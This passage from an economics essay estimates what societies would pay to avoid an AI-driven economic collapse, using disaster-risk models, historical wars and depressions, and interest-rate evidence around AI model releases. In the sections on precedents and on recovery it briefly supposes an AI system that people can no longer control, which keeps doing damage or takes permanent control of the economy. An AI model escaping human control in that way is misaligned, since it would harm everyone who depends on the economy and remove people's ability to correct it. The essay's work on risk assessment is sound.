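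The same formula applies to Chen's household, whose consumption falls by 25 percent in a singularity. At γ = 4, the household would pay 0.9 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, and 8.8 percent to remove a 1 percent yearly chance. Society as a whole would pay less, because in Chen's model the AI owners gain more than the household loses.

Many people expect the danger from AI to be concentrated in a transition, after which systems are either under control or have already caused a disaster. Removing a temporary danger is worth less than removing a permanent one, because people who get through the transition face no further risk. The table shows this for a 0.1 percent yearly chance of collapse at γ = 4.

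| How long the danger lasts | 30% loss | 50% loss | 64% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| 20 years | 0.8% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| For ever | 1.3% | 4.7% | 12.7% |

Removing a danger that would last ten years is worth more than a third as much as removing one that would last forever, because people value the near future more than the distant future. In Barro's economy, the next ten years account for 38 percent of the value of all future consumption.

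Timing also matters within the transition. A 0.1 percent yearly risk of collapse adds up to about 1 percent over ten years. If people faced that 1 percent risk of losing half their consumption all at once, they would pay 2.2 percent to avoid it. If the risk were spread over the decade, they would pay 1.8 percent, because even if the collapse came, they would probably have had a few normal years first.

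All of these payments continue forever, although the danger lasts only ten or twenty years. If people paid only during a ten-year transition, they would give up about 4.7 percent a year to avoid a 50 percent loss, instead of 1.8 percent a year forever. The 4.7 percent is about what they would pay each year to avoid a permanent danger.

### Which inputs matter most

In the one-off case with π at 5 percent, b at 0.5 and γ at 4, WTP is 9.5 percent. Raising each input by a tenth has the following effect.

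| Change | New WTP |
|---|---|
| π rises from 5% to 5.5% | 10.3% |
| γ rises from 4 to 4.4 | 10.9% |
| b rises from 50% to 55% | 12.6% |

Willingness to pay depends most on the size of the loss, b. A 10 percent increase in b adds about four times as much to willingness to pay as a 10 percent increase in π.

This comparison understates the importance of π, because we know so little about it. Reasonable people could easily disagree about π by a factor of ten, whereas estimates of γ from share prices mostly lie between 3 and 6.5. When π is small, WTP is nearly proportional to it. With a 50 percent loss and γ at 4, WTP is 9.5 percent if π is 5 percent, 1.1 percent if π is 0.5 percent, and 0.1 percent if π is 0.05 percent.

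Assuming that the loss is permanent has an even larger effect. Suppose consumption falls by half, stays there for five years and then returns to where it would have been. With an intertemporal elasticity of 2, this is as bad as a permanent loss of about 12 percent, and WTP drops from 9.5 to 0.8 percent. People with such a high elasticity don't much mind a few years of low consumption if they know it will recover. People with an elasticity of 0.25, the value in the older utility function when γ is 4, would mind more, but their WTP would still be only 2.4 percent, a quarter of the value for a permanent loss.

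The elasticity therefore greatly affects the WTP to avoid a temporary collapse, but it has no effect on the WTP to avoid an immediate permanent one. It has a small effect for a permanent yearly danger. If q is 0.1 percent and each collapse takes half of consumption, lowering the elasticity from 2 to 0.25 raises WTP from 4.7 to 5.1 percent.

A WTP estimate is thus hard to interpret without the assumed depth, probability and duration of the collapse. For a one-off 5 percent chance of a permanent loss of 30 to 50 percent, WTP is 2.5 to 9.5 percent when γ is 3 or 4. It would be much lower if the economy recovered within a few years.

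### From willingness to pay to a spending ceiling

No safety programme is likely to remove the whole risk. If a programme removes a fraction f of it, π falls to (1−f)π. Writing D for (1−b)^(1−γ) − 1, the most it could be worth is

WTP = 1 − [(1 + πD)/(1 + (1−f)πD)]^(−1/(γ−1))

The table applies this to a 5 percent chance of collapse at γ = 4.

| Share of the risk removed | 30% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|
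| One tenth | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Half | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| All | 3.0% | 9.5% |

Removing half of the risk is worth slightly less than half as much as removing all of it, because if the collapse still happens, people have to keep paying for the programme when they can least afford it. In Martin and Pindyck's model of repeated catastrophes, halving a risk is worth more than half as much as eliminating it, so their rule for partial reductions should not be used for a one-off danger.

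Usually nobody knows in advance how well a programme will work. For a one-off risk, the most worth paying for a programme depends only on the average amount by which it reduces the risk. It is the same for a programme with a one-in-five chance of removing half of the risk as for one that is certain to remove a tenth of it. If the collapse would take half of consumption, the most worth paying for either programme is 0.9 percent of consumption for ever, or about 2.3 percent a year if the spending lasts ten years.

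Suppose a programme costs 1 percent of consumption a year for ten years, and the chance of collapse is 5 percent. With γ at 3 or 4, the programme must lower that chance by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile if a collapse would cause a 50 percent loss, and by 0.7 to 0.8 points if the loss would be 30 percent. The same spending would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of death by only about 0.04 points, using Jones's figures of $10 million for a life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

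These thresholds look modest when the starting risk is 5 percent but are demanding when it is much smaller. If the chance of collapse is only 0.5 percent, the programme has to remove about a third of the risk to be worth its cost at γ = 4 and a 50 percent loss. With the same γ and a 30 percent loss, it would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the risk. The case for spending this much to prevent a survivable collapse therefore depends on the chance being at least around 1 percent or the collapse being very deep. Cheaper measures could still be justified at lower probabilities.

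Governments can also prepare for a collapse instead of trying to prevent it, for example by maintaining backup payment systems or power plants that work without outside networks. Starting from a 5 percent chance of losing half of consumption, reducing the loss by a fifth, to 40 percent, is worth 4.3 percent of consumption at γ = 4. This is almost as much as halving the probability, which is worth 4.5 percent. Faster recovery could be worth even more, because WTP falls so much when the loss is temporary.

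The cost of a programme includes any benefits from AI that people give up. Barro calculates that a permanent change in growth of 0.1 percentage points a year is worth about 2.1 percent of output every year in his main case. Suppose a safety rule lowers the chance of losing half of consumption from 5 to 4.5 percent, but permanently slows growth by 0.1 points. The lower risk is worth 0.9 percent, so the rule costs more than twice as much as it is worth, even if enforcing it is free. If the rule only delayed the growth by a few years, it would cost far less, and its benefit might exceed its cost.

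## Whether wars and depressions can stand in for an AI-driven collapse

Risk aversion, γ, is the historical input most likely to carry over to AI, because it describes people rather than disasters. People who lose 30 percent of their consumption presumably suffer about as much after a cyberattack as after a war. The disagreement about γ is also tolerable, since removing a one-off 5 percent chance of a permanent 30 percent loss is worth 2.5 percent of consumption at γ = 3 and 4.6 percent at γ = 6.4, the value that Nakamura and colleagues estimated.

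Estimates from wars and depressions may still not carry over to an AI-driven collapse. Share prices reflect shareholders' attitudes, but a collapse in wages would hit many people who own no shares. If losses in past disasters fell unequally, investors may have feared losses larger than the average, in which case a γ fitted to average losses is too high. And if investors overweight disasters partly because they distrust their estimates of the odds, as in one reading of Meyerheim's model, they should overweight an AI-driven collapse even more, since its odds are harder to estimate.

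The disaster probability, p, does not apply to an AI-driven collapse, because it is estimated from how often wars, depressions and similar events have started, and none of the 60 falls on Barro's list began with a failure of AI. Surveys are a poor substitute. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That figure combines extinction with outcomes that people survive, and it excludes a severe collapse that ends after ten years.

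History is more useful if AI makes the old causes of disaster more frequent instead of adding a new one. If AI raised the yearly chance of an ordinary disaster by a tenth, the harm in Barro's main case would equal the loss of 3.6 percent of output every year. This calculation needs no separate list of AI disasters, though it still depends on an estimate of how much AI raises the chance of ordinary ones.

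### The argument over disaster sizes

The best argument for using the sizes of past collapses is that they show how far modern economies have fallen while still functioning. French consumption fell by 58 percent during World War II, but people still farmed, traded and paid taxes. Skills and technical knowledge mostly survive a collapse, and people find ways around whatever has broken. If this surviving knowledge and ability to adapt determine how deep a collapse goes, the cause may not matter much, and a century of collapses with very different causes is good evidence about the next one.

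Barro's list allows a rough test of this idea because it gives the cause of each fall. The last column of the table shows what people would pay to remove a 5 percent chance of a permanent collapse if its size came from that group of falls. It uses the one-off formula with γ at 4.

| Cause | Falls | Range | Average | WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World War II | 18 | 18–64% | 42% | 9.6% |
| World War I | 13 | 16–35% | 25% | 2.4% |
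| Great Depression | 16 | 15–36% | 24% | 2.2% |
| Depressions after 1945 | 11 | 15–30% | 20% | 1.6% |
| All 60 falls, including two from the Spanish Civil War | 60 | 15–64% | 29% | 4.6% |

The falls in World War I, the Great Depression and the depressions after 1945 are similar in size, partly because Barro counts only falls of at least 15 percent. Their similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that wars and depressions can stand in for an AI-driven collapse. World War II does not fit the pattern. Using the sizes of its falls gives a willingness to pay (WTP) six times as high as using those of the depressions after 1945, so the 4.6 percent for the whole list is an average over causes that may have little to do with AI.

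Countries also tend to stop publishing statistics in their worst years, so the list of past disasters favours economies that kept functioning. Most of the large falls happened when many more people lived on farms and could feed themselves, and when shops and banks did not depend on electronic networks. Similar damage today might therefore reduce consumption more, although it might reduce it less because rich countries have more inessential spending to cut. Finally, a war usually stops when one side surrenders, but an AI system that people could no longer control might keep doing damage.

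The sizes of past disasters are therefore reasonable scenarios for an AI-driven collapse, but they don't give its probability distribution. For a particular route to collapse, it makes more sense to use the past disasters that resemble it than to average over all of them.

### Four routes and their nearest precedents

Of the ways AI could cause a collapse, conflict most closely matches the historical disasters. AI might help start a war, for example through a mistaken warning of an attack, or make one harder to stop, but most of the economic damage would still come from bombing, blockade and the diversion of output to the military. World War II is the obvious precedent, with an average fall in real GDP per person of 42 percent in the countries on Barro's list. The comparison fails for a nuclear war, because the data include no nuclear exchange between countries.

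A **disruption of infrastructure**, such as an attack on power grids and payment systems, has no clean precedent, because in wars networks failed along with factories, houses and governments. Perhaps the nearest case is the West Bank and Gaza, where Barro reports that GDP per person fell by 44 percent from 1999 to 2003. Besides the fighting and destruction, closures kept many workers and goods from reaching their markets. Those closures lasted for years, whereas engineers might restore a disabled network in days or weeks. The WTP to avoid such a short disruption would then be far below the figures in the table. The exception is an attack that destroys equipment such as large transformers, which take a long time to replace.

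The precedent for an engineered pandemic is the influenza of 1918–20, whose economic effects are hard to separate from those of World War I. Consumption per person is also a poor measure of a pandemic's harm because it leaves out the dead. It can even rise after a plague, because the survivors have more land and equipment each. Real wages in England rose after the Black Death. A model of consumption losses could therefore treat a terrible pandemic as a mild disaster, or as no disaster at all. Such a model works better for losses caused by people staying at home to avoid infection.

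*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh with scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse as AI takes over human tasks. In the Great Depression, millions of people lost their jobs and output fell too. If AI replaces workers because it is cheaper and better, labour income could fall while output rises, and GDP data would show a boom.

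### A fall everywhere at once, with no recovery

Past disasters always left some countries unharmed. Even World War II appears on Barro's list for only 18 of his 35 countries. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a similar event, which would hit any given country with probability 18/35 and cost the other countries nothing. At γ = 4, each country would pay 5.4 percent of its consumption to remove the danger. If the event were certain to hit every country, that would rise to 9.6 percent. An attack on software used worldwide could hit every country at once, which would raise WTP even if each country's loss were no larger.

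Recovery from a worldwide collapse could also be slower, because there would be nobody outside it to send help. After 1945 the United States sent food, machinery and money to Western Europe, and Nakamura and colleagues estimate that France regained nearly all of what it had lost. Outside help does not guarantee such a recovery, since Japan received it too and its estimated lasting loss is 41 percent.

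In the same estimates, consumption falls by 29 percent in the average disaster and ends up 14 percent below its old path. Suppose consumption stays down by the full 29 percent for seven years before this partial recovery. With an intertemporal elasticity of 2 and γ at 4, removing a 5 percent chance of such a disaster is then worth about 1.4 percent of consumption. If consumption never recovered, WTP would double to 2.8 percent.

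Whether an AI-driven collapse would be permanent depends on its cause. If people lost control of the economy to AI systems for good, there would be no recovery. After a cyberattack, the knowledge needed to rebuild would still exist, and AI might speed up the rebuilding. If it did, the historical recovery rate would be too low an estimate, and WTP would be lower.

### A boom before the fall

Wars and depressions usually cut consumption below the level people had been used to for years. An AI-driven collapse could follow a boom, in which case even a large fall might leave people no poorer than they are today.

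Wachter and Wachter give three scenarios for the output that AI adds by 2030. The table shows how far output would then have to fall to return to its starting level. The last column applies to a society that must either accept the boom, with some chance that consumption then halves permanently, or forgo the boom and avoid that risk. The figures treat output as consumption and assume that everyone shares the boom equally.

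| Scenario | Output added by AI | Fall that cancels the boom | Largest acceptable chance of losing half, at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Transformative | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Singularity | 58% | 37% | 42% |

At γ = 2, the acceptable chances are 5, 20 and 58 percent. After the largest boom, a 30 percent fall would leave people 11 percent richer than before the boom. Barro's method would still count the fall as a disaster, because it measures each fall from the last peak.

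Under constant relative risk aversion, willingness to pay depends only on the proportional loss, so a society that started paying after the boom would give up the same share of its consumption as one that never had a boom. The share would differ if people had to pay before the boom.

In an example with two equally weighted periods, consumption is 1 today and 1.58 later, with a 5 percent chance that the later amount halves. Without the boom to 1.58, people would give up 9.5 percent of today's consumption to remove the risk. With the boom, they would give up 2.8 percent under the older utility function with γ at 4, because they dislike sacrificing now for a time when they will be richer. With Barro's later preferences and an elasticity of 2, they would give up 11.9 percent, because they don't much mind giving up consumption early and halving a larger economy is a larger loss. A prior boom therefore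 reduces what people would give up to avoid a collapse only if the elasticity is low.

A boom could also end in a financial crash, for which 1929 is the natural comparison. According to Wachter and Wachter, five American technology companies expect capital spending of about $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4 percent of American GDP. Even if all that spending stopped, the direct loss would be far below the usual 10 percent threshold for a disaster. The crash would have to spread through banks and household spending to reach that threshold.

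### Higher output and lower consumption for most people

Every model used so far to calculate WTP has a single representative consumer, who gains whenever total consumption rises. Chen shows that ordinary households can lose even when the total rises. Suppose they start with 70 units of consumption and AI owners with 30. In his main calibration, total consumption rises by half, to 150, but the households' share halves. They end up with 52.5 units, a loss of a quarter, while the owners' consumption more than triples to 97.5.

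A representative consumer would pay nothing to prevent this event, because average consumption has gone up. But at γ = 4, the households would pay 2.2 percent of their consumption to remove a one-off 5 percent chance of it. No list of disasters would include the event, since GDP and average consumption would both be at record levels.

Society should not necessarily spend 2.2 percent on prevention, because taxing the owners would cost it much less than giving up the extra output. Under Chen's assumption about waste, a 20 percent tax on the owners' consumption would restore the households to 70 units, even though a tenth of the revenue would be lost. The case for prevention depends on whether governments would collect and pay out that money, which is a political question outside the model. A single-consumer model understates what most people would pay, but part of that payment would be for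 protection against a government that doesn't share the gains.

### What investors can hedge

A hedge is an asset that pays when its owner is worse off. Nobody can hedge extinction, because no one would be left to collect the payment. A hedge against a survivable collapse could be valuable, because survivors would value an extra unit of consumption more than usual.

The risk of extinction lowers the price of a safe bond, while the risk of a survivable collapse raises it. Under the older utility function with γ at 4, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises the safe interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The same chance that consumption halves lowers the rate by 0.1 × (16 − 1), or 1.5 points, because the bond then pays out when an extra dollar of consumption is worth 16 times as much. With Barro's later preferences, the rate falls by about 0.7 points.

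Individual investors can hedge a survivable collapse, but society can't, because every payout has to come from someone else. The best hedge depends on how AI causes the collapse. In Chen's model, shares in AI companies protect households because the companies prosper while households lose income. Those shares would be a poor hedge if the collapse came from AI malfunctioning. Government bonds might do better, but inflation destroyed much of their value in past wars.

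Chen's results also show how extinction risk weakens a hedge. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends if one in five singularities causes extinction, while the price of other shares falls only from 13.3 to 12.0 times dividends. The gap narrows because AI shares are a useful hedge only against singularities that people survive.

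The model does not offer a reliable way to infer the danger from high share prices. Chen notes that the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but says that faster earnings growth explains part of this. In the model, the price of non-AI shares also rises, from 9.8 to 13.3 times dividends, when the chance of a singularity rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. Barro gave up the older utility function, which Chen uses, partly because it produces this implausible result.

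### What interest rates reveal

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a sign of what investors expect from AI. They consider an AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year and one that causes extinction. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise well before either outcome. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries, they find that higher expected growth is associated with higher long-term real rates.

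In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either such AI was probably still decades away or markets were badly wrong.

But their two cases leave out the risk of a collapse that people survive, which pushes rates down. At γ = 4, an extra 0.4 points of expected growth a year would raise the safe rate by about 1.5 points in the standard model, but a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing half of consumption would cancel this out. Investors could therefore take AI very seriously, expecting both faster growth and some danger, while interest rates did not change. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a 2026 version of the paper does recognise that greater uncertainty about future consumption can lower rates.

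Unequal gains can have the same effect. The Marginal Revolution blog post *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Caleb Maresca models households that differ from one another. In his main calibrations, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe rate falls to almost zero and the equity premium rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth to people who hold risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer.

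New goods are a smaller complication. If AI creates things that people badly want, extra consumption stays valuable even as people get richer, and interest rates rise less. A comment in *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* suggests that new goods have weakened the link between growth and rates in the past without breaking it. Low rates would then still be some evidence against widespread expectations of very fast growth, but they are much weaker evidence that investors see no danger.

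### Bond yields when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in yields instead of their level. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured yields on American government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

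To test whether chance could explain this, they compared the results with those for random dates in the same years. After allowing for the many bonds they tested, a result this extreme would occur about 4 percent of the time for a window of 15 days on either side if releases had no effect. For the 30-day window it would occur 13 percent of the time, so the evidence for the average release is only moderate.

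Yields fell more around releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi identified these releases by checking whether the predicted date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved closer. It did for 17 releases, and yields clearly fell around them. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with γ at 2, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these would add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points, which they consider surprisingly large. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation, because it should affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, but their relative prices moved.

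Fear of a survivable collapse could explain the fall in yields with a much smaller change in beliefs. With Barro's later preferences and γ at 4, yields would fall by the same amount if each release raised the yearly chance of permanently losing half of consumption by about 0.014 percentage points. The direction also fits, since faster progress could plausibly bring more danger. Andrews and Farboodi find no consistent movement in the S&P 500, but this barely tests the explanation, because such a change would lower share prices by only about a third of a percent. But 30 such changes would raise the yearly chance of collapse by 0.4 percentage points, which is a large increase in danger for investors to have discovered in three years.

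Other explanations fit about as well. Besides the shift in wealth that Maresca models, AI may increase the demand for safe bonds by enriching people who save much of what they gain. Faster growth could also make government debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this effect could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of any rise in the safe rate. Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts somewhat against the debt explanation. They mention rare disasters as a possible explanation but don't estimate how much of the fall in yields disasters could explain.

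The response of yields may also depend on whether a model is open, meaning that anyone can download it, or closed, meaning that it stays on its developer's computers. Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. If investors were reacting to the danger of misuse, one might have expected the opposite pattern, since developers have less control over a model that anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample includes only laboratories whose flagship models are closed, so the overall effect of AI news on yields may be smaller than they estimate.

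A higher equity premium would not necessarily mean a higher risk of disaster either. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI booms can raise the premium on all consumption from 0.4 to 3.5 percent at γ = 3, with no change in the risk of disaster. Shares do best in a boom, when people are already rich and value the extra money least, so investors demand a higher average return to hold them.
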